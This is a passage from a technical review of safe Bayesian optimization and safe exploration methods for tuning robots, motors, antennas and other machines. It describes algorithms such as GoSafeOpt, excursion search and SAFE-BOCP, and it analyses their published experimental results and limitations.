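Even without a gap, SafeOpt can waste trials because it maps the boundary of the safe region in all directions, including where the scores are clearly poor. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes GoOSE, an algorithm that explores the boundary only when there is a reason to.

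GoOSE takes suggestions from an ordinary optimizer, such as the upper confidence bound rule, and checks them against two sets. The pessimistic set contains settings that are safe even if g is as low as its lower bounds allow. The optimistic set contains every setting that might still prove to be safely reachable. The optimizer may suggest anything in the optimistic set, and GoOSE then does one of the following:

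- If the suggestion is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE runs it.
- If it is not, GoOSE runs safe settings that could help to show that the suggestion is safe.
- If the evidence rules the suggestion out, GoOSE removes it and asks the optimizer for another.

In the expansion example, suppose the safe region extends to 1.10 and the optimizer suggests 1.15. GoOSE would first run 1.10, find a lower bound of 0.12 there, and then run 1.15. If the optimizer suggested 1.00 instead, GoOSE would run it immediately. It might never explore the region below 0.90.

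The safety claim for GoOSE is the same as for SafeOpt, and the worst-case number of trials is similar, since a difficult problem may require exploring the whole boundary of the safe set. On simulated functions with one and two parameters, Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt, a 2018 method that first expands the safe set and then optimizes within it. The advantage was clearer with two parameters, where the boundary has more points that are irrelevant to the optimum.

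These tests probably favoured GoOSE. The score was also the safety function, so settings at the boundary had the lowest scores of any safe settings, and every trial there added to the regret. On many machines the best settings are close to a limit, as with a robot arm that works fastest near its maximum torque. On such machines, GoOSE would have to explore that part of the boundary too.

Another simulation used terrain from real maps of Mars and had a rover look for a route that avoided steep slopes. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as an earlier safe exploration method to find its first route.

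### Crossing a gap with a backup policy

SafeOpt assumes that a run cannot be interrupted. On a robot, however, a computer can monitor the run and switch to a backup policy, a known controller that returns the robot to a safe state. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to try settings outside the known safe set and look for safe regions that unsafe settings separate from it.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state. Next, it tries safe controllers from other starting states to learn where each one can take over. Finally, it tries controllers from anywhere in the search range, and switches to a backup policy if the robot reaches the edge of the set of states known to be recoverable. If a new controller completes its run without a switch, GoSafe adds it to the safe set and explores the region around it.

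Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from an arm that a motor rotates in a horizontal plane. But GoSafe has to explore combinations of starting states and controller parameters, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added state variable. According to Sukhija and colleagues, this exploration is already difficult with more than three state variables. A robot arm's hand has six, three for position and three for velocity.

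GoSafeOpt, their own algorithm, collects backup policies without extra trials. Each time a controller completes a safe run, the algorithm stores every state that the robot passed through. If the robot is ever in one of those states again, that controller should be able to finish the run safely, just as it did before. While testing an unknown controller, the algorithm lets it continue only as long as some stored controller a and state z satisfy

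l(a) ≥ Lₛ(‖z′ − z‖ + Δ)

for every safety function. Here z′ is the robot's current state, l(a) is the lower bound on g for controller a, and Lₛ limits how fast g can change with the state. The distance Δ is the furthest the state can move before the next check.

Suppose g is the arm's clearance from a wall, a stored controller keeps at least 10 centimetres of clearance, and Lₛ is 1. For simplicity, the state is the hand's position. With 100 checks per second and a top speed of 1 metre per second, Δ is 1 centimetre. The unknown controller may continue while the hand is within 9 centimetres of a stored position. If the next check finds the hand 9.5 centimetres away, the stored controller takes over, and the clearance will be at least 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 centimetres. Δ must also include the distance the hand can travel during any delay in switching, or the hand may travel too far.

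The safety theorem for GoSafeOpt keeps SafeOpt's assumptions and adds several about the robot:

- The computer measures the state at regular intervals, and engineers know how far it can move between measurements.
- The future depends only on the current state and the controller, and not on how the robot got there.
- They also know how fast g can change with the state.
- Each safety function is the worst value of some quantity during the run, such as the smallest distance to a wall.

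The last condition rules out limits on a total accumulated over a run. If a run may use at most 100 joules, an unknown controller could use 60 before the switch and the backup policy another 60 afterwards, for a total of 120.

A backup policy also has to exist for the machine. Once a runaway reaction has begun in a chemical reactor, there may be no controller that can return it to a safe state. GoSafeOpt is also not guaranteed to find every safe region. If the controllers in a distant region always take the robot far from any stored state, the backup policy will interrupt every attempt to test them. The optimality theorem applies only if the search can eventually discover the region that contains the best setting.

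Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, which had to follow a path close to a wall. The algorithm tuned three stiffness gains, each between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, and started from 0.6. In three searches of 50 trials, neither GoSafeOpt nor a SafeOpt variant for larger search spaces violated a safety constraint, and GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers than the variant did. Its best controller tracked the path more accurately than the manufacturer's.

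This is good evidence that the method works on a real arm. However, Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the hardware task had separate safe regions, so the better result may have come from faster exploration within one region. Also, by the formula for records without violations, three searches without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 63% of searches.

In the simulations, which included more trials, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe on the task with the separate safe region, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The roughly four unsafe trials in 4,000 happened during GoSafeOpt's SafeOpt stage, not while it was testing unknown controllers with a backup policy ready. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. A larger β could prevent these failures but would slow the search.

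### More parameters and borrowed data

With ten values per parameter, a list of candidates has 1,000 settings for three parameters and a million for six. The model also learns more slowly when there are more parameters, because a trial gives little information about settings that differ from it in several parameters at once.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeCtrlBO, an algorithm for problems with about 6 to 20 parameters. It models each function as a sum of simpler functions that each depend on only some of the parameters. A trial with a new value of one parameter therefore provides information about that value in combination with many values of the others.

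Adding the effects of separate gains saves trials only if the sum describes the machine well. Suppose the safety margin is 0.8, and raising either of two gains alone reduces it to 0.5. A model that adds the effects predicts a margin of 0.2 when both gains are high. If the gains amplify each other, the true margin could be −0.1. SafeCtrlBO can include terms for such interactions, but with each added term the model needs more computation and learns more slowly.

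SafeCtrlBO also drops the search for possible expanders, which takes a lot of computation. During expansion it instead runs the most uncertain setting near the edge of the safe set. On an electric motor with six controller gains, this reduced the time per trial from about 48 to 28 seconds. In five searches of 100 trials, the best controller had a performance score of 28.8, up from 11.7 for the initial controller. Two SafeOpt-style methods without the additive model reached 21.4 and 23.7.

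There were 39 threshold violations in the same five searches. Wang and colleagues distinguish a hard limit on the control signal, which protects the motor from excessive current, from softer requirements on performance and steady-state error, and they report no violations of the hard limit. By the definitions used here, the soft requirements are feasibility constraints, so breaking them did no harm.

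The violations are still a warning, because the algorithm used the same kind of confidence bounds for all three requirements. Some of the 39 violations may be due to noisy measurements at settings that were acceptable on average. But if the bounds failed for the soft requirements, the motor may have stayed within the hard limit only because it never came close to it. Wang and colleagues recommend physical interlocks and emergency shutdown for safety-critical machines.

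A newer way to reduce the number of trials is to use data from a similar machine. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does this for mobile network antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. To tune an antenna's tilt, the algorithm compares how different antennas respond to changes in beam width. It picks the antenna with the most similar response, adds ten data points from that antenna's tilt model to the new model, and then runs SafeOpt. In simulation, this made the early search more efficient than starting from one safe setting.

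Borrowed data can also reveal safe regions beyond a gap. In one example from the paper, data from another antenna identified three separate safe regions before the search had tried anything outside its starting point, so no backup policy was needed.

However, the borrowed data is reliable only if the two antennas behave alike. SafeOpt's theorem assumes that every measurement comes from the system being tuned, with errors that average zero. If the new antenna has 0.1 less margin than the old one at every tilt, all ten borrowed points overstate its margin by 0.1. SafeOpt doesn't add any uncertainty for this difference, so the model may classify unsafe settings as safe. That risk may be acceptable when an unsafe setting only weakens a phone signal, but on a robot arm engineers should widen the intervals for borrowed data, or use it only to decide which settings to investigate first.

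## Algorithms for when some failures are acceptable

If a robot falls onto a mat, someone spends a few minutes standing it up again, and the experiment continues. When failures are this mild, engineers can accept losing time or parts in a failed trial because it shows where the limits are.

Suppose that, on the dial whose two safe regions score up to 70 and up to 95, settings in the gap between them only stop the machine until someone resets it. A search that starts in the lower region could try a setting in the gap, fail, and go on to the upper region. If the failed run and the reset together take as long as three runs at 70 points, the laboratory loses 210 points. If later runs then score 95 instead of 70, nine of them are enough to make up the loss. SafeOpt would never cross the gap, even if the laboratory could tolerate a hundred resets.

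In 2022, Kim and colleagues found that the best choice of algorithm depends heavily on how many failures are allowed. They compared versions of SafeOpt with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a small population of settings and create new ones by mixing and randomly altering them. One evolutionary algorithm rejected any new setting if the closest setting already tried had been unsafe. When failures were unlimited, on a test function with four separate safe peaks, the evolutionary algorithms found much better settings than most of the SafeOpt-style methods but generally made more unsafe trials. When the first unsafe trial ended the search, the algorithm with the neighbour check usually failed early and did extremely poorly, and two of the SafeOpt-style methods came out ahead.

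When the searches started from only one isolated peak, none of the algorithms reached the best peak, even when they were allowed unlimited failures.

### Constrained expected improvement

To include a constraint in expected improvement, count an improvement only if the trial satisfies the constraint:

I(x) = max(0, f(x) − f*) if g(x) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

where f* is the best score among the safe trials. If the models of f and g are independent, the average of I is the expected improvement multiplied by the probability that the trial is safe:

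EIC(x) = EI(x) × P(g(x) ≥ 0) = EI(x) × Φ(μ(x) / σ(x))

Here μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of g, not of f. With several constraints, the formula has one probability for each.

In this illustrative example, a robot arm's best safe score is 80, and g is its torque margin in newton-metres. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 82 ± 4 | 88 ± 6 |
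| Expected improvement | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Predicted margin g | 6 ± 3 | −2 ± 4 |
| Probability of being safe | 98% | 31% |
| Constrained expected improvement | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Ordinary expected improvement would choose B by a wide margin, while the constrained version ranks A slightly higher. If B's predicted score rises to 90, its constrained expected improvement becomes 3.1 and the constrained version chooses B, which has a 69% chance of failing. Safe Bayesian optimization with β = 2 would reject B in both cases because the lower bound on its margin is −10.

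The rule allows this risk because it counts a failed trial as zero improvement, the same as a safe trial with a low score. That is reasonable if a failure only uses up one trial. If each failure also takes as long to repair as five trials, an engineer could divide the rating by the expected time. Setting A takes 1.1 trials on average and B takes 4.5, so when B's predicted score is 90, the ratings become 2.4 for A and 0.7 for B.

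The formula also scores each trial as if it were the last, so it assigns no value to any information a failure provides about the boundary.

The independence assumption can make the rating too high. If the arm gets its best times from high torque, a run that turns out faster than predicted probably also has less margin than predicted. The largest improvements then tend to come from unsafe runs, where they don't count, but the product of the two averages doesn't reflect this.

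In their 2026 survey, Stenger and colleagues list two more limitations. The rule needs a safe setting to start from, because f* is otherwise undefined, and it must be modified to handle noisy scores. They recommend considering constrained max-value entropy search, an information-based method that eases both problems. When no safe setting is known, a common workaround is to ignore the score and try the setting most likely to be safe until one succeeds.

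### A damaged robot in simulation

*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) tested constrained expected improvement on a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot that costs around €250,000. The robot had damaged joints and had to learn to crawl quickly without exceeding a limit on its total contact force. SafeOpt would have needed an initial safe set, which is hard to provide when nobody knows what the damage is. The researchers instead simulated the intact robot, collected about 1,500 ways of crawling, and used the speed and contact force of each as initial predictions for the damaged robot.

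Each search had 30 trials. The search using ordinary expected improvement had a median of about 29 unsafe trials under each of the four types of damage. A search that treated speed and low force as separate objectives had more than 22. The constrained search had fewer than 10 under three types of damage and 14 under the fourth. It also found faster safe gaits, although the difference in speed was not statistically significant for one type of damage.

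This is a large improvement, but up to a third of the trials still exceeded the force limit, and nearly half did in the worst case. On the real iCub, this failure rate would be acceptable only if the limit were well below the force that breaks the robot.

### When a failed run returns only a label

Constrained expected improvement needs a model of g, which is difficult to fit when a crash destroys the measurement. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. A successful run returns a score and a measured quantity s, such as a motor current, while a failed run returns only the label "failed".

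Ordinary Gaussian process regression requires a number for every trial, so it cannot use a label of success or failure. A classifier can use the label but discards the measured values. It would treat successful runs at 60 and 100 amperes as the same, although the second may have come much closer to failing.

The model that Marco and colleagues propose uses both kinds of data. They assume that a run fails when s exceeds a threshold c, so the safety function is g = c − s. Each trial then restricts the possible values of s:

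- After a successful run, s is close to the measured value and no higher than c.
- After a failed run, s is at least c, and every value above c fits the label equally well.

These one-sided restrictions make exact predictions hard to calculate, so the algorithm approximates them with a normal distribution. The probability that a new setting succeeds is then Φ((c − μ)/σ), where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of s. The model of the score is fitted only to successful runs, which avoids the distortion caused by assigning failed runs a large penalty.

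If the threshold c is unknown, the algorithm estimates it together with the kernel's parameters by looking for the values that best explain the data. It requires c to be higher than any reading from a successful run. Suppose the highest such reading is 104 amperes, and a run fails at a setting where the model predicted 115 with a standard deviation of 5. The predicted probability of this failure is 84% if c is 110 but only 0.1% if c is 130, so a threshold as high as 130 is implausible.

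A failure is always more likely under a lower threshold, so the estimated threshold tends to settle just above the highest reading from a successful trial. How far above depends partly on an assumption the engineers make before the search.

All of this requires that engineers know what causes the crash and can measure that cause in successful runs. If a robot falls because its foot slipped, the model will still attribute the fall to high current and may lower the threshold for no reason.

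Stenger and colleagues describe a simpler way to handle crashes. After each crash, the algorithm records a made-up score based on a pessimistic prediction from its model. For example, if the model predicted 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the algorithm might record 40. This discourages nearby trials without recording a score as low as −1,000, and the method works with most other forms of Bayesian optimization. But it doesn't use the current readings, so it cannot estimate a threshold.

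### The jumping quadruped

Marco and colleagues tested their method on Solo, a light four-legged robot with eight motors. The robot had to jump as high as possible, and higher jumps need more current. If the current exceeds a limit, which nobody knew in advance, the voltage drops, the control boards switch to a safe mode, and all the motors shut down, so the robot lands badly and crashes.

The algorithm tuned four controller gains, two for the knees and two for the hips. The score was the greatest height the robot's body reached, and s was the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors. A failed jump gave no value for either the score or s.

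Ten of the 50 trials failed. Between trials 12 and 34, the search mostly produced high jumps mixed with failures. It then moved away from the failures to safer settings, where the jumps were generally lower. The best setting, found in trial 26, was close to the region of failures. The researchers repeated it ten times and measured an average height of 0.784 metres, with a standard deviation of about 2 millimetres.

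The highest jump from earlier manual tuning was 0.65 metres. Marco and colleagues report an improvement of about 34%, which matches the increase in height above the robot's resting position of 0.25 metres, from 0.40 metres to 0.534. Measured by total height, the improvement is 21%.

A cautious limit on the current could have excluded the best jump. The ten repeats used an average of 104.5 amperes, so a limit of 100 would have restricted the search to lower jumps. The failures were therefore probably worth accepting on this robot, which could keep jumping after ten crashes. The comparison with manual tuning is less certain, because the experiment included only one search and the paper doesn't report how many trials or crashes the manual tuning took.

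The algorithm estimated the current limit at 112.34 amperes, and Marco and colleagues suggest storing this value for later safety mechanisms. Storing it is useful, but it is an estimate of where the robot fails, with no safety margin. In their simulated tests, where the true threshold was known, the estimates were slightly too high on average, which is dangerous because a limit set too high allows currents that cause failure. The robot made ten successful jumps at about 104.5 amperes, so there is much better evidence for a limit near that value.

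### A benchmark with and without the threshold

The same paper compares seven methods on three standard test functions with 2, 6 and 10 parameters. Each search started from a safe setting and ran for 100 trials, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. The constraint divided the search range into equal numbers of alternating safe and unsafe blocks.

Three of the methods gave failed trials a penalty score and then used ordinary expected improvement. The high penalty was the worst value the function could take, the middle penalty was the score of the first trial, and the adaptive penalty was the worst score so far. Another method, PIBU, learned from success and failure labels alone and expanded its safe region from the starting point.

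| Method | Given the threshold | Safe trials, 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Yes | 100% | Not run | Not run |
| Constrained expected improvement | Yes | 75% | 48% | 93% |
| PIBU | No | 96% | 81% | 86% |
| Crash-constraint method | No | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| High penalty | No | 70% | 65% | 53% |
| Middle penalty | No | 70% | 64% | 50% |
| Adaptive penalty | No | 69% | 64% | 51% |

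SafeOpt had no failures because it never left the block where it started, but this also kept it from finding better settings elsewhere. With 6 and 10 parameters, it required too much computation to run. PIBU had few failures because it also searched near its starting point, but it missed better blocks. With 2 and 6 parameters, its regret was higher than the crash-constraint method's.

On all three functions, the penalty methods made fewer safe trials than the crash-constraint method and had higher average regret. Half of the search range was safe, so choosing settings at random would have made about 50% of the trials safe. With 10 parameters, the penalty methods' share of safe trials was barely higher than that.

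Constrained expected improvement had lower regret than the crash-constraint method with 2 and 10 parameters, but the comparison favored it because it was given the true threshold and the constraint's value even after a failed trial. A real crash would not provide that value. With 6 parameters, it had higher regret despite these advantages. Only 48% of its trials were safe in that case, so using the true threshold does not guarantee few failures when the selection rule allows risky trials.

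### Spending a failure budget

None of the rules so far depends on how many failures are still allowed. Constrained expected improvement chooses the same setting whether there are ten spare drill bits or one. Excursion search, which Marco and colleagues proposed in 2020, adjusts how much risk it takes as the failure budget runs down.

The algorithm keeps ρ, the minimum probability of being safe that it currently requires. If ρ is above 50%, it considers only settings that meet this requirement and runs the most promising one. If ρ is 50% or lower, it drops the requirement and multiplies each setting's rating by its probability of being safe, as in constrained expected improvement. Unlike that method, it rates a setting by the estimated probability that its score will cross the model's guess at the best achievable value.

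After each trial, the algorithm converts ρ to z = Φ⁻¹(ρ), the matching point on the standard normal distribution, and adds

u = (2.33 − z) F/b + (−2.33 − z) b/(2r)

where F is 1 if the trial failed and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures left, and r is the number of trials left. The values 2.33 and −2.33 correspond to requirements of 99% and 1%. A failure therefore moves ρ toward 99%, and the move is larger when few failures remain. The second term moves ρ back toward 1%, faster when there are many failures left for the remaining trials.

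Suppose ρ is 10%, a trial fails, and 90 trials remain:

| Failures left | New requirement ρ |
|---|---|
| 9 | 18% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 1 | 99% |

The search continues to take risks with nine or five failures left. It becomes selective with two left, and with one left it is close to its most cautious. When none are left, ρ stays at 99%.

If the trials go well, the search takes more risk. With nine failures and 90 trials left, each success moves z 5% of the way to −2.33. With nine failures and only 18 trials left, each success moves it 25% of the way. This rule assumes that unused failures are worthless once the search ends. That is true of a limit on how often a technician will reset a machine, but not of spare gearboxes, which the laboratory could keep. Engineers who want parts left over can give the algorithm a smaller budget than their stock.

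Marco and colleagues compared excursion search with two constrained methods that did not account for the failure budget. They allowed each method 100 trials and ten failures. On a function with six parameters, excursion search had an average regret of 0.09, compared with 0.14 and 0.33 for the other two. It made 90 safe trials on average, while the others reached the failure limit sooner and made 61 and 68. It also found a better controller than either of them for a simulated cart-pole.

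On a function with ten parameters, excursion search made only 28 safe trials on average, though the other methods made only 15 or 16. A search that stays within ten failures for 100 trials must make at least 90 safe ones, so most of the excursion searches presumably ended early, after failures at settings with a predicted safety of 99%. The cautious stage depends on how accurate the model of the constraint is, and a few dozen trials give that model very little data when there are ten parameters.

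### Spending a budget of violation size

In the cooling-system study by Xu and colleagues, which limited the total size of violations, the algorithm chose the setting with the highest constrained expected improvement, but only among settings that were unlikely to use too much of the remaining budget:

P(cost of violation at x ≤ λB) ≥ 1 − ε

where B is the budget left, λ is the share of it that one trial may use, and ε is a small probability, for example 1%.

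Each violation uses up an amount of the budget equal to the square of its size in kelvin, so a budget of 10 with λ = 1 allows a single trial to exceed the 331-kelvin limit by √10, or about 3.2 kelvin. Suppose the model predicts 332 kelvin for some setting, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The setting will probably violate the limit, but the search may still try it because the chance of exceeding 334.2 kelvin is about 0.3%. Once earlier violations have used 9 of the 10 units, a trial may reach only 332 kelvin. The same setting then has a 50% chance of exceeding the allowed temperature, so the algorithm rejects it.

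Setting λ = 1 lets one trial use the entire budget. With λ = 0.2, the first violation is at most 1.4 kelvin. Xu and colleagues found that λ made little difference in their simulation and used 1, but a smaller value is more cautious when the model is new and predicts poorly.

The simulated system had three settings: the position of an expansion valve and the speeds of two fans. With a budget of 10, the algorithm reduced power use by about 9% in 20 steps, compared with the best of the initial safe settings. It progressed slightly faster than ordinary constrained optimization and much faster than a safe method. The ordinary method caused high temperatures after step 12 because it made large changes to the valve while the indoor fan ran slowly. Doubling the budget to 20 brought little further benefit.

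Even with a budget of zero violations, the algorithm improved faster than the safe method. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safe method wasted trials enlarging its safe set, while theirs approached the boundary only when there was something to gain. Some of the algorithm's speed advantage therefore comes from how it chooses trials, not from permission to violate the limit.

This approach requires measuring the size of every violation. If a crash returns only a label, there is no excess to subtract from the budget, so engineers would have to count failures instead.

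### Holding the violation rate below a target

Every method so far relies on a model's probability of failure, which can be badly wrong. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed SAFE-BOCP, which corrects for an overconfident model. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows the model's intervals according to the results of recent decisions.

The algorithm is SafeOpt with a variable β. After each trial, it updates a running excess e, where α is the target violation rate, T is the number of trials and η is the size of each adjustment:

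e ← e + η(F − a), with a = (Tα − 1 − 1/η + e₁/η) / (T − 1)

Here F is again 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 after a safe one, and e₁ is the starting value of e. When e is between 0 and 1, the algorithm picks β so that the interval contains the true value with probability e under the model. When e is negative, the algorithm sets β to zero and treats any setting with a predicted g of at least zero as safe. When e reaches 1, β is infinite, and the algorithm may run only the initial safe settings.

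For 50 trials with a target of 10%, η = 2 and e₁ = 0, the allowance a is about 0.07. The search begins very boldly, with β = 0. If a trial is unsafe, e rises to 1.86 and the algorithm returns to the initial safe settings. Each safe trial lowers e by 0.14, so the algorithm must run seven trials at those settings before it can explore again, at first with β = 1.5. After six more safe trials, β is back to zero.

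This forced retreat guarantees a limit on the number of unsafe trials, because they can happen only while e is below 1. In this example the limit is five, whatever the shape of g and however wrong the Gaussian process is. SafeOpt's guarantee, by contrast, requires the right kernel and a correct bound on how complicated g is.

However, SAFE-BOCP still needs initial settings that are safe every time it returns to them. It also cannot enforce very low failure rates, because its proof does not hold when a is negative, which in this example happens for any target below 3%.

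The guarantee covers the total number of failures but not their timing. After 40 safe trials in a row, e has fallen to −5.7, and the rule would then permit four unsafe trials in a row while β stays at zero. Four spoiled items in a row might be acceptable on a production line, but a laboratory that needs a week for repairs after each failure could lose a month.

When measurements of g are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading is well above zero. For the total to stay within the target with 90% probability over 50 trials, the reading must be at least 2.9 standard deviations of the noise above zero. If an initial safe setting has a smaller margin, trials at that setting will often count as failures, and the search may get stuck there.

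Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt in simulations with 25 trials and a target of at most 10% unsafe trials for SAFE-BOCP. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid complexity limit, it made no unsafe trials and reached about 85% of the best possible score, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt violated its requirement of no unsafe trials, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below 10% and reached about 87.5% of the best possible score. SAFE-BOCP also met its targets on a set of film ratings, for which the right kernel was unknown. These results support the main claim, but none of the tests used physical hardware, where a safe setting can become unsafe as parts wear.

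### Falling back on a standard choice

Avery and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to their blood-pressure constraint, which compares a new drug with an upper estimate of what the standard treatment would have achieved. The estimate is based on a model's prediction errors in earlier data. Suppose the model predicts a reduction of 10 units under the standard treatment. If the true reduction exceeded the prediction by more than 2 units in only 1% of earlier patients, the upper estimate is 12.

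The standard treatment is also the fallback that the algorithm can return to after too many violations. It satisfies the constraint by definition, since it cannot be worse than itself. SAFE-BOCP likewise returns to its initial safe settings, but here the fallback is a treatment doctors already use.

The upper estimate will sometimes be too low, and the algorithm will not notice those violations. To make room for them, it aims for a stricter rate than the one the user requested:

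α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

where ε is the probability that the estimate is too low. With a requested rate of 5% and ε = 1%, the algorithm aims for about 4%. If the constraint contains four such estimates, each with a 1% chance of being too low, the target falls to about 1%, which leaves hardly any room to explore.

In the tests, the algorithm kept violations below the requested rate, while ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded it. When new choices were allowed to be only slightly worse than the standard, the algorithm returned to the standard choice more often and found less improvement.

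Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. In a trial with 200 patients, a 5% violation rate allows ten patients to do worse than the tolerance, with no limit on how much worse.

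## Constraints for agents that act step by step

A reinforcement learning agent chooses many actions during a run. One action may cause something to break several seconds later, and the actions in between may all come too late to prevent it.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

Suppose a delivery robot drives toward a wall at 4 metres per second. Ten times a second it either coasts or brakes, and braking reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed v with deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4 metres here. If the robot is still moving at 4 metres per second when it is 3 metres from the wall, a limit on clearance would count this state as safe, even though the robot would hit the wall at 2 metres per second if it braked from then on.

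The impact is a failure state. At 3 metres failure is already unavoidable, so the safety function has to include the speed:

g = distance − v²/(2a)

The robot must also check where its next action leads. At 4.3 metres, g is 0.3, but one more step of coasting covers 0.4 metres and makes g negative.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave names to these stages. Applied to the robot, they are:

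| Distance at 4 m/s | Stage | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 m | Safe | Coast or brake, and stop in time either way |
| 4.3 m | Critical | Stop in time, but only by braking now |
| 3.0 m | Supercritical | Hit the wall more slowly |
| 0 m | Fatal | Nothing |

They tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which more fuel f gives more power but can cause a damaging vibration h, called humming. The agent can change the fuel by at most 0.05 per step. After each change, the new humming is the larger of 2fh and f/5, where f is the new fuel level and h the old humming. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², where f and h are both the new values, and any reward below −1 counts as damage.

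With f = 0.9 and h = 1, the reward is 3.2, far more than the best policy's average of 1.17 per step, but the state is supercritical. Humming grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5, and the agent cannot reduce the fuel fast enough. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, and the sixth reward is about −1.65.

To avoid such states, the agent estimated the lowest reward it would receive if it took an action and then switched to a backup policy. One backup policy raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it at higher levels. The agent learned another from a teacher's data by maximizing the lowest future reward, because a policy can earn a high total reward and still include a fatal step. In two experiments, the agent explored much of the safe region without causing damage, and the resulting data were good enough to find the optimal policy.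 However, the simulated turbine has no randomness, so a backup policy that worked once would always work from the same state.

### Reaching a state and returning from it

An agent can also end an experiment by getting stuck in a harmless state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore sets three requirements for every state the agent visits: the state must be safe, the agent must be able to reach it through safe states, and the agent must be able to return from it through safe states.

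For example, a rover stands on a square of height 3. It can drive down any step but can climb only one level at a time, and it sinks into soft ground. Its four neighbouring squares are:

| Square | Height | Ground | Safe | Reachable | Returnable | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East | 1 | Firm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South | 5 | Firm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
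| West | 3 | Soft | No | Yes | No | No |

The eastern square may become allowed later. If the rover learns that the north-eastern square is firm and has a height of 2, it can return from the east through the north-eastern and northern squares, climbing one level at a time.

SafeMDP, proposed by Turchetta and colleagues, applies SafeOpt's method to such maps and moves the agent to each new measurement by a safe route. It requires advance knowledge of where every action leads, so only the safety of the states is unknown.

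Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already dealt with uncertain movements. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to its home state after a recall) ≥ δ

Here δ is the required probability of success, not the allowed probability of failure. A single return policy has to work across all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose a valley has one exit, equally likely to be in the north or the south, and the agent can't recover from a wrong turn. A way out certainly exists, but any return policy that has to choose without further information succeeds only half the time.

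Finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a real map of Mars, covering 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. After 15,000 steps, it had reduced the uncertainty of its height map by these amounts:

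| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover under the strictest rule learned more than twice as much. The 70% rule produced by far the best map, but it allows up to a 30% chance that the rover cannot get home. That risk may be acceptable for a cheap rover near the end of its mission, but not for the only rover on the planet.

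By 2016, AI safety researchers were treating safe exploration as a general problem for autonomous agents. Engineers could often protect a robot by programming a response to each known danger, such as making a helicopter climb when it flies too low. This works when there are few dangers and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Better exploration could increase the danger, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get into more trouble than one that acts at random. The proposed remedies included learning in simulation, copying demonstrations, and having a trusted policy or a person oversee risky actions.

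### A safety measure that the agent learns

Requiring an agent to be able to return is sometimes stricter than necessary. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spaceship that can hover at several heights. At one of them, it can stay in the air forever but can never climb back to where it started. The paper calls such a state viable, because at least one sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely.

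Their safety measure for a state is the number of actions that keep the system viable or, if actions are continuous, the size of the range of such actions. For the delivery robot, the measure is 2 at a distance of 4.6 metres (it may coast or brake), 1 at 4.3 metres and 0 at 3 metres. A falling measure is therefore a sign of danger before any failure occurs.

The agent can learn this measure without a model of how the machine moves. An action that leads directly to failure gets a value of zero, and any other action gets the estimated measure of the state it leads to. Over many trials, the zeros spread backward from the failures to the states from which failure is unavoidable. A Gaussian process extends the estimates to untried actions. Among the actions that are probably safe, the agent prefers those with more uncertain estimates.

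In simulations of a spaceship and a running robot, 8% of the samples ended in failure, about 20 of 250 for the spaceship and 40 of 500 for the robot. The robot failed more often near one boundary, where the measure drops abruptly without warning, and had few or no failures near the others.

Heim and colleagues say the method can guarantee safety only after the measure has converged. Their convergence proof requires unlimited random sampling, including failures, and doesn't cover the Gaussian process version. They recommend the method for machines that are hard to model and whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots. Forty falls might be acceptable for such a robot, but a supervisor would stop a delivery robot after its first collision with a person.

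### The constrained Markov decision process

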